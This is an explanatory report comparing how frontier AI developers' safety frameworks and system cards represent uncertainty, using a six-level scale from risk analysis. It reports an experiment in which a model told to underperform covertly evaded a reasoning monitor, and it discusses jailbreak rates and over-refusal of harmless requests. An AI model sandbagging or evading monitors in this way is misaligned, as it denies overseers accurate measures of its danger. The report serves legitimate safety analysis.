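# How Frontier AI Risk Assessments Represent Uncertainty

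## Levels of uncertainty in risk analysis and the documents they are applied to

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish assessments of whether those models could contribute to a catastrophe. The harms they consider include a biological attack planned with a model's help, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and a model that acts against its developer's intentions. There is no record of such catastrophes from which to estimate their frequency, so every assessment rests partly on judgement, and developers have to choose how to express their uncertainty. Some assessments give a worst case, others use a word such as "low" or a single number, and a few assign probabilities to a range of outcomes. Analysts of nuclear plants and chemical works have faced the same choice for decades. *Uncertainties in risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell,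 1996) sorts the options into six levels, which can be used to compare the AI developers' documents.

### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on dangerous capabilities. In it, the developer names the capabilities it will look for and sets capability thresholds, the levels at which it promises stronger safeguards. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which has been in force since July 8, 2026. The developer uses the framework to decide in advance, and in general terms, what evidence will lead to what response.

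A system card, which Google calls a "model card", accompanies the release of a particular model. In it, the developer reports how the model did on tests of dangerous abilities, describes the safeguards, and usually judges whether the model has reached a threshold in the framework. The card supports the decision to release that model with those safeguards.

Risk reports are newer and broader. Anthropic commits to publishing one every three to six months under the current version of its policy, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, covers several models at once, including their use inside the company, and assesses each threat separately before reaching an overall judgement. It informs the decision about whether the developer can continue operating as it does now, given all its models and safeguards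 together.

According to Anthropic's log of policy changes, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request external review of risk reports since April 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote an external review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted passages, but it made no redactions. A reviewer who has only the report depends a good deal on how the developer expressed its uncertainty, because they can test a calculation by changing an input but can do little with the word "low" except agree or disagree.

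### Risk, chance and ignorance

In safety engineering, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) takes this definition from an international safety standard and applies it to harmful events that AI causes or worsens. Multiplying probability by severity gives the expected value, or average loss. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths has the same expected value as one certain death, but few people would manage the two alike. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, Paté-Cornell (2025) calls the expected value insufficient for a risk-averse decision maker, who gives extra weight to the extremes. She would describe a risk by the chances that losses exceed different levels.

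Such a description involves two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is variation from chance, which remains even when the process is well understood. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Paté-Cornell illustrates the difference with a die. If the die is known to be fair, each face has a probability of 1/6, and the uncertainty about the next throw is aleatory. If the die may be loaded, the probabilities themselves are in doubt, and that uncertainty is epistemic. The practical difference, according to Abrahamsson's *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis* (2002), is that further study can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty.

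A large part of the uncertainty about AI is epistemic. Touzet and colleagues point to the lack of historical data, outside researchers' limited access, and the way developers make the models. An optimisation procedure fits billions of internal values to data, so even the developer has no blueprint from which to predict behaviour. A model's behaviour in the laboratory also does not settle how it will behave elsewhere. Running a test a thousand times instead of a hundred reduces the effect of chance on the score, but not the uncertainty about whether the test resembles the real task.

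### The six levels, with one example worked through all of them

Abrahamsson, a fire-safety engineer at Lund University, matched each of Paté-Cornell's levels to methods of calculation. The table follows that account.

| Level | Treatment | What the analyst states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hazard identification | The harm could happen |
| 1 | Worst case | The largest possible loss, with no probability |
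| 2 | Plausible upper bound | A deliberately pessimistic loss, short of the worst imaginable |
| 3 | Best estimate | One central figure |
| 4 | Single risk curve | The probability that harm exceeds each given size, with chance and ignorance merged |
| 5 | Family of risk curves | Several such curves, whose spread represents ignorance |

An invented example shows how much the answer depends on the level. Suppose an analyst is estimating how many AI-assisted attacks of a certain kind will succeed per year. The analyst's median for the number of attempts per year is 10, with a 90% range of 2 to 50, meaning a 5% chance that the true number is below 2 and a 5% chance that it is above 50. For the chance that any one attempt succeeds, the median is 1% and the 90% range is 0.1% to 10%. Both quantities are lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a normal distribution, and they are independent. The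 number of successes per year is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success.

At level 0, the analyst states only that attackers could use the model in a particular way. This can be enough to support a policy of accepting no risk, or a precaution that costs so little that it needs no justification, though Abrahamsson finds few practical decisions of either kind.

At level 1 the analyst assumes that everything goes wrong. An analyst who assumes 50 attempts would therefore estimate 50 successes, but nothing in the inputs rules out 200 attempts. Abrahamsson makes the same objection to worst cases in general, since someone can always imagine a still less likely event that makes the scenario worse. Level 1 is reasonable when knowing the largest possible loss is enough to make the decision, which is rare.

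Engineers usually avoid that problem by working at level 2. Designers of public buildings, for instance, plan for a severe fire that they could reasonably expect. In the example, the analyst multiplies the two upper figures, 50 attempts and a 10% chance, and gets 5 successes per year. Each input is at its 95th percentile, but the product is at about the 99th. The chance that the true figure is higher is about 1 in 90, compared with 1 in 20 for each input. The Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) calls this added pessimism "compounding conservatism" and says that its size varies a great deal from case to case and that its extent in practice is unclear. The National Academies' *Uncertainty and Variability*, a 2009 chapter on environmental health risks, warns that choosing high percentiles for several variables leaves the result at an unknown percentile.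 The percentile is known here only because the example supplies the full distributions, which an analyst working at level 2 would not have.

Upper bounds can also put risks in the wrong order, which is a more awkward problem. Imagine a second threat that analysts understand better, with a median of 1 success per year and a 90% range of 0.5 to 2. Its upper bound is 2, compared with 5 for the first threat, but its average is about 1.1, compared with 0.43. Anyone allocating a budget according to upper bounds would favour the first threat, which does less damage on average. Abrahamsson, following Paté-Cornell, makes the general point that there is no theoretical reason for a ranking by plausible upper bounds to match a ranking by averages.

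Level 3 gives 10 times 1%, or 0.1 successes per year, which is one every ten years. This is the median, but Abrahamsson's account of the level also allows the mean or the mode (the peak of the distribution) as the best estimate. In this example the mean is 0.43 and the mode is about 0.005, so three analysts with identical beliefs could report "best estimates" that differ by a factor of eighty. This is why calls for best estimates are of little value if nobody defines the term, as the National Academies remark.

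The average exceeds the median because lognormal uncertainty is multiplicative, so a chance of success ten times the median is as plausible as one a tenth of it. The high possibilities raise the average much more than the low ones reduce it. If 0.1%, 1% and 10% are equally likely, for instance, the median is 1% but the average is 3.7%, because 10% is nine percentage points above the median and 0.1% is only 0.9 below it. In the full example, the average of 0.43 is at about the 80th percentile, so the analyst thinks the true value is four times as likely to be below the average as above it. The average is still the right figure for adding up losses over many such threats.

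At level 4 the analyst keeps the whole distribution. The product of two independent lognormal quantities is itself lognormal, and its spread follows from theirs. On the scale of natural logarithms the standard deviation is ln(5)/1.645, or about 0.98, for attempts and ln(10)/1.645, or about 1.40, for the chance of success. The squares add:

σ = √(0.98² + 1.40²) ≈ 1.71

median = 10 × 0.01 = 0.1

mean = 0.1 × exp(1.71²/2) ≈ 0.43

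95th percentile = 0.1 × exp(1.645 × 1.71) ≈ 1.7

The same method gives a 5th percentile of about 0.006. When the inputs have distributions that are harder to work with, analysts use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each input, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times.

The analyst now has a distribution for the yearly rate, but the number of successful attacks in any given year also depends on chance. If successes occur independently, their number follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for rare events. Combining this with the uncertainty about the rate produces the single risk curve of level 4. The probability of at least one success in a year is about 20%, of at least two about 7.5%, and of five or more about 1.6%. Abrahamsson notes that risk analysis in its simplest form leaves out uncertainty due to ignorance and puts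 best estimates into the formula. Here, a best estimate of 0.1 for the rate gives a 9.5% probability of at least one success, less than half the figure that includes uncertainty about the rate.

At Level 5, the analyst keeps the two kinds of uncertainty apart by drawing one curve for each possible rate. If the rate is 0.006, the probability of at least one success in a year is 0.6%; if it is 0.1, 9.5%; if it is 1.7, about 81%. The single curve's 20% is an average over worlds where such attacks almost never happen and worlds where they happen most years. It would also be 20% if everyone knew the rate to be about 0.22. Further research would be wasted in that case but might change the estimate greatly in the example, and only the family of curves distinguishes the two.

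These figures assume independence, which may not hold. Paté-Cornell warns in her 2025 essay that the chances of failure may be much greater than an assumption of independence implies. Touzet and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an attacker whose first hundred phishing attempts fail uses those failures to design the next attempt. If attempts and success tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.5 between their logarithms, the average doubles to about 0.85 and the 95th percentile rises to about 3. The median stays at exactly 0.1, so reporting only the median would hide the change.

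### Sensitivity analysis and verbal estimates

Sensitivity analysis means changing an estimate's inputs or assumptions to see how much the result changes. In the example, increasing the number of attempts from 2 to 50, with the chance of success fixed at 1%, raises the result from 0.02 to 0.5. Increasing the chance of success from 0.1% to 10%, with attempts fixed at 10, raises it from 0.01 to 1. The chance of success therefore matters more and is the better subject for further research. The National Academies recommend doing this analysis early and drawing the results as a "tornado diagram" of horizontal bars, with the longest at the top, so that analysts can reserve the harder methods for the inputs that affect the result most.

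Sensitivity analysis has no level of its own in Paté-Cornell's scheme. It starts from an estimate and shows which assumptions the estimate depends on, but attaches no probability to any of the alternatives. A reader who learns that the answer could be 0.01 or 1 does not learn which is more likely, or how likely either is. A best estimate with a sensitivity analysis is therefore reasonably classed as level 3, though it provides more information than a best estimate alone. For some decisions this is enough, since a conclusion that holds under every reasonable change of input may not need probabilities.

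Verbal estimates, which are best judgements of risk in words with no stated numerical meaning, fit the scale badly. Paté-Cornell observes that qualitative assessments generally end in adjectives, such as a "small" risk, or in a statement that one risk is bigger than another. She objects that such results do not allow a rational comparison of risks, generally leave out dependencies, and often mix what experts know with what they feel. Yet someone who calls a risk "low" is giving a central judgement, not just naming a hazard or setting a bound, so the word belongs at level 3, as a best estimate without the number.

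That placement is a little generous. Section headings in Anthropic's August 2026 report include the phrases "somewhat unlikely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". These phrases have a clear order, but they don't show how far apart the probabilities are, and nobody can multiply "unlikely" by "somewhat unlikely" to get the probability of both events. In the attack example, one reader might take "low" to mean 0.1 successes a year and another might take it to mean 1.7. Tying each word to a range of probabilities reduces the problem. Touzet and colleagues cite the UK's National Risk Register, in which the government places threats from pandemics to cyberattacks on a grid of likelihood and impact categories. They call this semi-quantitative.

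### Why the level should follow the decision

Full treatment of uncertainty can be complex and costly, and much of Paté-Cornell's 1996 paper concerns when it is justified. She did not argue that every analyst should work at the highest level of her scale. In a passage that Abrahamsson quotes, she says that people have long made sound decisions about risk without quantifying uncertainty at all, but that analysis is extremely helpful when the problem is complex and the information needs structure.

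The attack example supports her view. Suppose a regulator has a risk tolerance, a stated amount of risk that it will accept. If the limit is ten successes a year, the upper bound of 5 is enough to show that the risk is acceptable, and no further analysis is needed. If the limit is one a year, the upper bound is above it and the best estimate of 0.1 is below it, so the regulator needs the distribution. This gives a 9% chance that the true rate is above the limit, and the regulator can then decide whether 9% is too much. If the limit is 0.2 on the average rate, the decision depends on which statistic the analyst reports, because the median is below the limit and the mean is above it. Level 5 is worth the effort when the regulator has the option to wait and learn more, because it separates uncertainty that research might resolve from uncertainty that it cannot.

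The National Academies recommend much the same rule for environmental regulation. They advise starting with a simple analysis, stopping if one course of action is clearly best, and refining only where the choice stays unclear and a mistake would be serious. They also consider the harm from delay, since people may go on breathing or drinking the substance while the analysts work. But to know that a simple analysis is enough, analysts have to know roughly how large the uncertainties are, and they can't learn that from a single best estimate. They seem to need at least a range or a sensitivity analysis before deciding that nothing more is required.

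### Carrying the scale over to AI

Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, brought the six levels into the AI literature in December 2025. They argue that aiming for the higher levels is critical in high-stakes decisions about AI, so that decision-makers see the full scope of the uncertainty. They also describe tools for reaching those levels. Where data are missing, expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts, can supply the inputs. Monte Carlo simulation can carry the uncertainty through to the result. Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes with probabilities attached, can handle events that depend on one another.

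Their version of the scale differs from Abrahamsson's in two ways. They describe level 2 as the maximum damage to the groups most likely to be affected, whereas Abrahamsson describes it as the worst that one can reasonably expect. Abrahamsson's description suits AI better, because many of the feared harms have no obvious exposed group comparable to the people living beside a polluted river. They also head the scale "levels of uncertainty reduction", which is misleading. An analyst who moves from a single estimate of 0.1 to a family of curves knows no more about attackers than before, but now includes uncertainty that the single estimate left out, so the result will normally look more uncertain.

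Touzet and colleagues' advice to aim high is in some tension with Paté-Cornell's advice to fit the analysis to the decision. The tension may be smaller than it looks, because her reasoning also favours a full analysis when an error could be catastrophic and the right choice is unclear. Touzet and colleagues also caution that people give precise-looking figures more weight than they deserve, and that quantitative methods are only as valid as their assumptions. The scale grades how fully an assessment expresses uncertainty, not how good the assessment is, so a risk curve based on three experts' guesses still counts as level 4.

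Their sharper criticism of developers is that published attempts to estimate AI risk are largely limited to tests of what models can do. They write that a capability score is only an input to a risk model and does not measure harm. Estimating risk also requires knowing who would attack, whom they would target, what route they would take, and how likely they are to be stopped.

### Four layers of an assessment

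When several steps separate a score from a risk, an assessment can treat uncertainty carefully at one step and hardly at all at the next. The National Academies describe an example from outside AI. For a rule on air pollution across US states, the Environmental Protection Agency ran a Monte Carlo analysis and published 95% confidence intervals. The simulation covered sampling error in the health studies and in the studies that put a money value on the benefits, but it assumed that the models of emissions and of how pollution travels had no error. The agency acknowledged this omission in words but did not account for it in the intervals, so they were not true 95% confidence intervals.

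Uncertainty can arise at four layers of an AI risk assessment. The measurement layer is the test result. For example, a model might solve 62 of 100 hacking tasks, with a statistical margin of roughly ten points either way. At the inference layer, assessors judge what the model can do outside the test, including its uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with the model than with other tools alone. The risk layer is the estimate of harm, and the decision layer is the choice of action, such as releasing the model, adding safeguards or holding it back.

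In the attack example, the 1% chance of success, with its range of 0.1% to 10%, belongs to the inference layer, and the 0.43 successes per year belong to the risk layer, but the test score of 62 is in neither. Someone has to infer "1% per attempt" from "62 of 100 tasks", and estimating the score's ten-point margin more carefully will not help with that step. The range for the chance of success spans a factor of 100, which is much larger than any sampling error in the test.

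Paté-Cornell designed her levels for losses, so they apply directly only at the risk layer. At the measurement and inference layers, they classify uncertainty about a different quantity. A bare test score is a point estimate, a single best figure without a range. A confidence interval adds a probabilistic statement, but it covers only sampling error. A decision is not an estimate, so at the decision layer one can classify only the form of uncertainty that the decision rule uses: whether it compares a single score with a fixed threshold, leaves a margin for error, or requires precautions until the developer can rule out the danger. A document can therefore have several levels at once, and a single grade for the whole would hide the differences. For example, a developer can publish error bars on every test score and still describe the risk with only a word. An outside model of AI-enabled cyberattacks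 shows that distributions at the inference and risk layers are possible for AI.

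## OpenAI: worst-case testing and precautionary classification

When OpenAI cannot tell how dangerous a model is, it usually acts on the more pessimistic answer. In July 2025 it began applying strict biological safeguards to models it had not shown to need them. A month later, before releasing a model anyone could modify, its researchers trained that model for harmful capability to see how dangerous it would become. Both methods bound the danger instead of estimating it, so they fall at level 1 or 2 of Paté-Cornell's scale, depending on whether the actual danger could be greater than what OpenAI assumed or tested.

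### How test scores lead to a classification

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its policy on capabilities that could cause "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Version 2 dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

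OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In the first area, a model is High if it gives meaningful help to a "novice", someone with basic relevant training, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI compares this help with what the novice could do using the tools of 2021. A model is Critical in the same area if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

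These thresholds describe abilities, so the classification belongs to the inference layer. OpenAI connects the classification to harm by describing what would follow if a model reached each threshold. For High in biology, it describes a significant increase in the likelihood and frequency of attacks by non-state groups, but gives no figure for the likelihood before or after the increase.

Staff first run automated tests on every model the framework covers. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the High or Critical level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, which can find that the model has reached either level, find that it has not, or ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies. The group uses what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment" and doesn't rely on any score alone.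 If it finds that the model has reached either level, it also reviews a report on the safeguards and the remaining risk. The group then makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the decision, and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI tries to test a model at its most capable. Testers use the highest settings, the best supporting software and a version that rarely refuses, and they add further training if the company plans to publish the model's weights (the internal values that make it work). OpenAI treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. The company writes that it incorporates this uncertainty into its assessments, but its Preparedness Framework contains no method for doing so.

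OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet Californian and European law, contains something like a rule. As an example of a safety margin, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It also says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from several threats, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, but these estimates use capability tiers that have no probabilities attached.

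The remaining risk must be "sufficiently" small, another term without a number. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch's critique of version 2, similarly complains that the passages on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, which weakens the commitment.

### Treating a model as High without proof

On July 17, 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code to carry out long tasks for a user. OpenAI announced in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it would treat the launch as High in biology and activate the corresponding safeguards. It soon did the same for the reasoning model in GPT-5, gpt-5-thinking. In an explanation copied by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that gpt-5-thinking could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological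 harm, but had chosen a precautionary approach.

Precautionary classification reverses the burden of proof, so the safeguards apply until someone shows that the model falls short of the threshold. Anthropic has adopted precautionary safeguards on similar grounds.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on September 3, shows the evidence behind such a decision most clearly. OpenAI hypothesizes that a lack of practical laboratory skill is the main obstacle for novices, so it tests whether a model can find and fix problems in experiments. It sets most cut-offs at the 80th percentile of experts' scores, and one at the experts' consensus score. Some of its models refuse biology questions that they could answer, so it also reports each score with refusals counted as correct.

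| Test of laboratory knowledge | Questions | Cut-off | Astra's score | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four cut-offs, one of them only because of the refusals. OpenAI thinks two of the three tests Astra passed may now be too easy to be informative. As a precaution, it therefore classed Astra as High, and added that laboratory studies of uplift might eventually change this conclusion.

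OpenAI counts refusals as correct, which is the closest the assessment comes to a true worst case. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly and refused 16, so it could have scored at most 54 out of 60, or 90%, in that run even if it knew every answer it withheld. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks and tested Astra before release, leaves refusals out. Its method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is an estimate rather than an upper bound. OpenAI's 90% is an upper bound only on the score in that run, because a better prompt or supporting tool could still improve the answers that Astra got wrong.

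### When a low score counts as reassurance

OpenAI reasons differently at the Critical threshold. It gave Astra four tests of biological prediction and design. It calls the cut-offs preliminary and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below the cut-off on all four tests, and its closest result was 0.528 against a cut-off of 0.600. OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical.

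If a test score is a lower bound on ability, however, a low score can rule out a high ability only when the cut-off is in the right place and the score falls short of it by more than better prompting, better tools or further training could add. OpenAI has evidence on part of this, because a version of Astra without the usual refusals got similar scores on some of these tests. It does not estimate how much the tests might still understate Astra's ability. "Not Critical" is therefore a qualitative best judgement, while "High" is a deliberately pessimistic assumption, although the card presents both as the same kind of finding.

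In cybersecurity, OpenAI first took a precautionary approach and then found stronger evidence. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), dated August 7, announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. By September, OpenAI believed that Astra met the Critical threshold. Its experts had asked the model to compromise a widely used browser and an operating system, and had supervised it for safety without offering ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws and produced working attacks on both. The attack on the browser's official release took 41 hours, including 29 spent on a less protected build.

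A demonstration of this sort establishes a lower bound on capability that already exceeds the threshold, without any assumption about what better testing might find. It still requires some judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems. Irregular, a security firm that tested Astra for OpenAI, saw it solve 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

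### The gpt-oss study

OpenAI needed a different approach for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. Anyone can download an open-weight model and retrain it, which can remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The developer also can't monitor how people use the model or withdraw it later. Testing only the released version would be a poor measure of what the model could do after a determined attacker retrained it.

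In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) acted as an attacker might, training gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. They then compared the retrained models with existing open and closed models on tests of dangerous capability. The retrained models did worse than o3, which OpenAI had classed as below High in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capability, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

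The design is much more demanding than an ordinary test, because few attackers have OpenAI's expertise in training its own models. Its result is still a plausible upper bound, not a worst case. The study covers only the training methods, data and effort that the researchers used, with the tools of mid-2025. Someone who retrains the model in 2027 may have better methods and can connect it to better software. Under OpenAI's own framework, any one round of testing gives a lower bound, which also implies that the result is not a worst case. Because released weights remain available, an open release needs a bound that will hold for years.

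The comparison with o3 has a further weakness. It can show that gpt-oss is below High only if o3 is also below High, and OpenAI had concluded this about o3 from tests whose results it regards as lower bounds on capability. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI had begun treating as High a few weeks earlier, was a model in the same family as o3, with a browser and other tools, so o3 was probably not far from the High threshold, at least in biology.

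Comparing a new model with those already available shows only how much risk the release adds. That is a sensible comparison for a company deciding whether to release a model, because withholding it achieves little if an equally capable one can already be downloaded. But if ten successive releases each raise the danger by 5%, the total rises by 63%, even though each developer can truthfully report that its own model changed very little.

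### What the bounds depend on

When OpenAI classified Astra as "High" in biology as a precaution, it assumed that the model was one step above its demonstrated capability. That makes "High" a plausible upper bound in the sense of level 2, so precautionary classification is not a worst case either. A worst-case assumption about Astra's biological capabilities would put it at Critical.

That bound is valid only if the model performs as well as it can in tests. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A drop of that size would be enough to turn a pass into a fail on some of the tests in the table. When Astra was also told to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately failed. The experiment is not evidence that Astra underperformed in the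 biology tests, where it had no such instructions. But OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably detect covert underperformance.

Bounds on safeguards depend on how hard someone tries to defeat them. OpenAI tests Astra against "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, and in one test it counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt within a given budget. In a separate test with a fixed set of adversarial prompts, Astra withstood 98.2% of those on the most severe biological topics, without the additional safeguards that protect the public version. If each attempt had an independent 1.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 84%. Real attempts are not independent, and the additional safeguards make success harder, so this calculation only illustrates how quickly the chance of a successful attack can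 grow with repeated attempts. Outside testers found no sufficiently serious jailbreak in Astra, but OpenAI thinks it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any such model.

The bound also applies only to the version tested. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of Astra's successor that rarely refused requests in one biosecurity test when its outer layer of safeguards was switched off. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all. Versions with full safeguards refused throughout, so users were probably never exposed. But a bound based on the earlier Astra's refusals would have been wrong for the new model. SecureBio had about two and a half weeks between first access and its final report.

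### The case for bounding, and what it leaves out

The main argument for this approach is speed. In August 2026, after a few days of test results, OpenAI publicly announced that it could not rule out Critical capability. It tightened security, extended its monitoring and paused work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. The capability was confirmed almost four weeks later. A company that waited for proof, or for a probability distribution, would have spent those weeks running a Critical model under weaker controls. A valid bound errs toward safety, and when the precaution is a small burden compared with the possible harm, there may be little reason to refine the bound.

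The precaution blocks some harmless requests. SecureBio found that Astra's safeguarded version refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how many attacks the extra refusals prevent, which a "High" classification does not measure.

A worst-case bound also cannot show how much a safeguard helps. Suppose safeguards stop 95 of every 100 people who try to misuse a model, and the most skilled attacker is among the five who get through. The worst case is unchanged, but average harm falls by 95% if those five are, on average, as dangerous as the rest. Worst-case testing suits gpt-oss because an attacker can remove much of an open model's protection. It is much less useful for a model that OpenAI runs on its own computers, because most of the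 safety argument for such a model concerns monitoring, account bans and refusals.

Ranking the models is also difficult. GPT-6 Luna, a small and cheap model, passed two of the four laboratory cut-offs on its reported scores, yet OpenAI gives it the same High classification in biology as Astra. The adjusted scores can also make a model look more dangerous because it refuses more often. A model that refused every question would score 100% and appear the most dangerous. Astra's adjusted scores rose sharply on some tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the increase to more frequent refusals.

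The rule also depends on how much doubt is acceptable when "ruling out" a capability, which OpenAI does not state. Requiring safeguards when there is a 30% chance that a model is High would be moderately cautious, but almost any capable model would qualify if a 1% chance were enough. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubts that OpenAI's November models deserve a Critical rating in biology, but is "not so confident that they don't". That much doubt would be enough for Critical under a strict reading of the precautionary rule, but OpenAI kept the models at High.

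### OpenAI's documents, layer by layer

| Layer | GPT-6 Astra in biology | The gpt-oss study |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Single scores, with an upper figure that allows for refusals | Scores after training for harmful capability |
| Inference | Level 2 for High; a judgement in words for "not Critical" | Level 2: below o3 even after retraining |
| Risk | Threats named; remaining risk "sufficiently" small | A comparison with existing models |
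| Decision | Safeguards unless OpenAI can rule out the capability | Release, informed by the upper bound |

The risk layer is the least developed. OpenAI describes attack scenarios and lists safeguards against them, but it does not publish estimates of how often attacks would occur or how many people they would harm. Naming a threat is level 0, and a finding that safeguards are sufficient is more a decision than an estimate. OpenAI's internal report on Astra's safeguards includes details that the company withholds because they might help attackers, so its staff may have a fuller analysis than the public.

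OpenAI reports measurement uncertainty for some tests but not others. It gives 95% confidence intervals for Astra's resistance to the fixed set of jailbreaks, such as 96.8% to 99.5% for the 98.2% above, but discusses the laboratory tests using percentages without intervals. If the questions are a random sample of those OpenAI could have asked, the adjusted 90% on tacit knowledge has an interval of about 80% to 95%, which begins at the cut-off of 80%. The adjusted 45% on published protocols has an interval of about 36% to 55%, which includes the cut-off of 54%. Sampling error alone could therefore have changed either result.

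The cut-offs are uncertain as well. OpenAI based the cut-off for unpublished protocols on 12 experts, and a random sample of 12 has a 7% chance of including nobody at or above the true 80th percentile. Some of the newer tests are also small. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of an exploratory test that uses 21 experimental results, in which the model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. If OpenAI scored each prediction as right or wrong, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points.

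## Google DeepMind and xAI: fixed test thresholds with and without a safety margin

OpenAI's advisers weigh test scores alongside other evidence and aren't bound by any single score. Google DeepMind and xAI have used some test results more mechanically, so that crossing a cut-off triggers a response or counts against release. Google DeepMind tests what a model could do without safeguards, and sets its warning threshold below the level it considers dangerous. In 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, set a limit on how often a model could answer questions it should refuse, and added no safety margin.

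### Google DeepMind's critical levels and alerts

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 17, 2026) calls its main thresholds "critical capability levels". To define one, staff identify the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the minimum abilities it would need. A model reaches the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if its help to people with low to medium resources results in "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The level for cyberattacks has similar wording.

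This definition refers to expected harm, so it involves the risk layer, whereas OpenAI's thresholds describe abilities. To apply the definition literally, an assessor would need more information than tests of the model provide.

Staff therefore rely on "early warning evaluations", tests built around particular attack scenarios, and set an alert threshold for each critical level. The alert should go off if a model might reach the critical level before staff next fully assess it. In the first version of the framework, Google DeepMind (2024) had already promised to run these tests often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level.

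Version 3.1 also introduced "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but less than severe. One covers models that can understand their situation and evade basic oversight. A model reaches this level when Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control. This standard is similar to OpenAI's precautionary rule. If a model reaches neither a critical nor a tracked level, Google DeepMind considers its risk acceptable without separately estimating harm.

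### What the margin has to cover

Google DeepMind says its tests call for caution because models improve between assessments and outsiders may work harder than the company's testers to get dangerous abilities out of a model. Both concerns can be expressed in test points. In a hypothetical example, staff believe that the critical level corresponds to 80% on a test of 100 tasks. Scores have risen by up to 6 points a month and assessments are three months apart, so progress could add 18 points before the next assessment. Outsiders' better prompts and tools could add another 7. An alert threshold of 55% would leave room for both increases.

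If progress then doubles to 12 points a month, the margin is too small. A model that scores 54% does not trigger an alert, but its successors could reach the critical level when outsiders use them about seven weeks later, roughly halfway to the next assessment. Sampling error matters too, since a score of 54 out of 100 has a 95% interval of about 44% to 63%.

Google DeepMind allows for this problem by saying that it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if the rate of progress suggests that its "safety buffer" is no longer adequate. But where it explains alert thresholds, it does not give the buffer's size or any data to justify it. The interval that the buffer must cover also varies, because Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, but fully assesses a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the improvement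 could undermine the original case for accepting the risk.

Google DeepMind may also raise the threshold after a model sets off an alert, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level still distant. This is reasonable if the test turned out to be too easy, but it lets the people who conclude that an alert was premature set the threshold for the next one. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the new tracked levels but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

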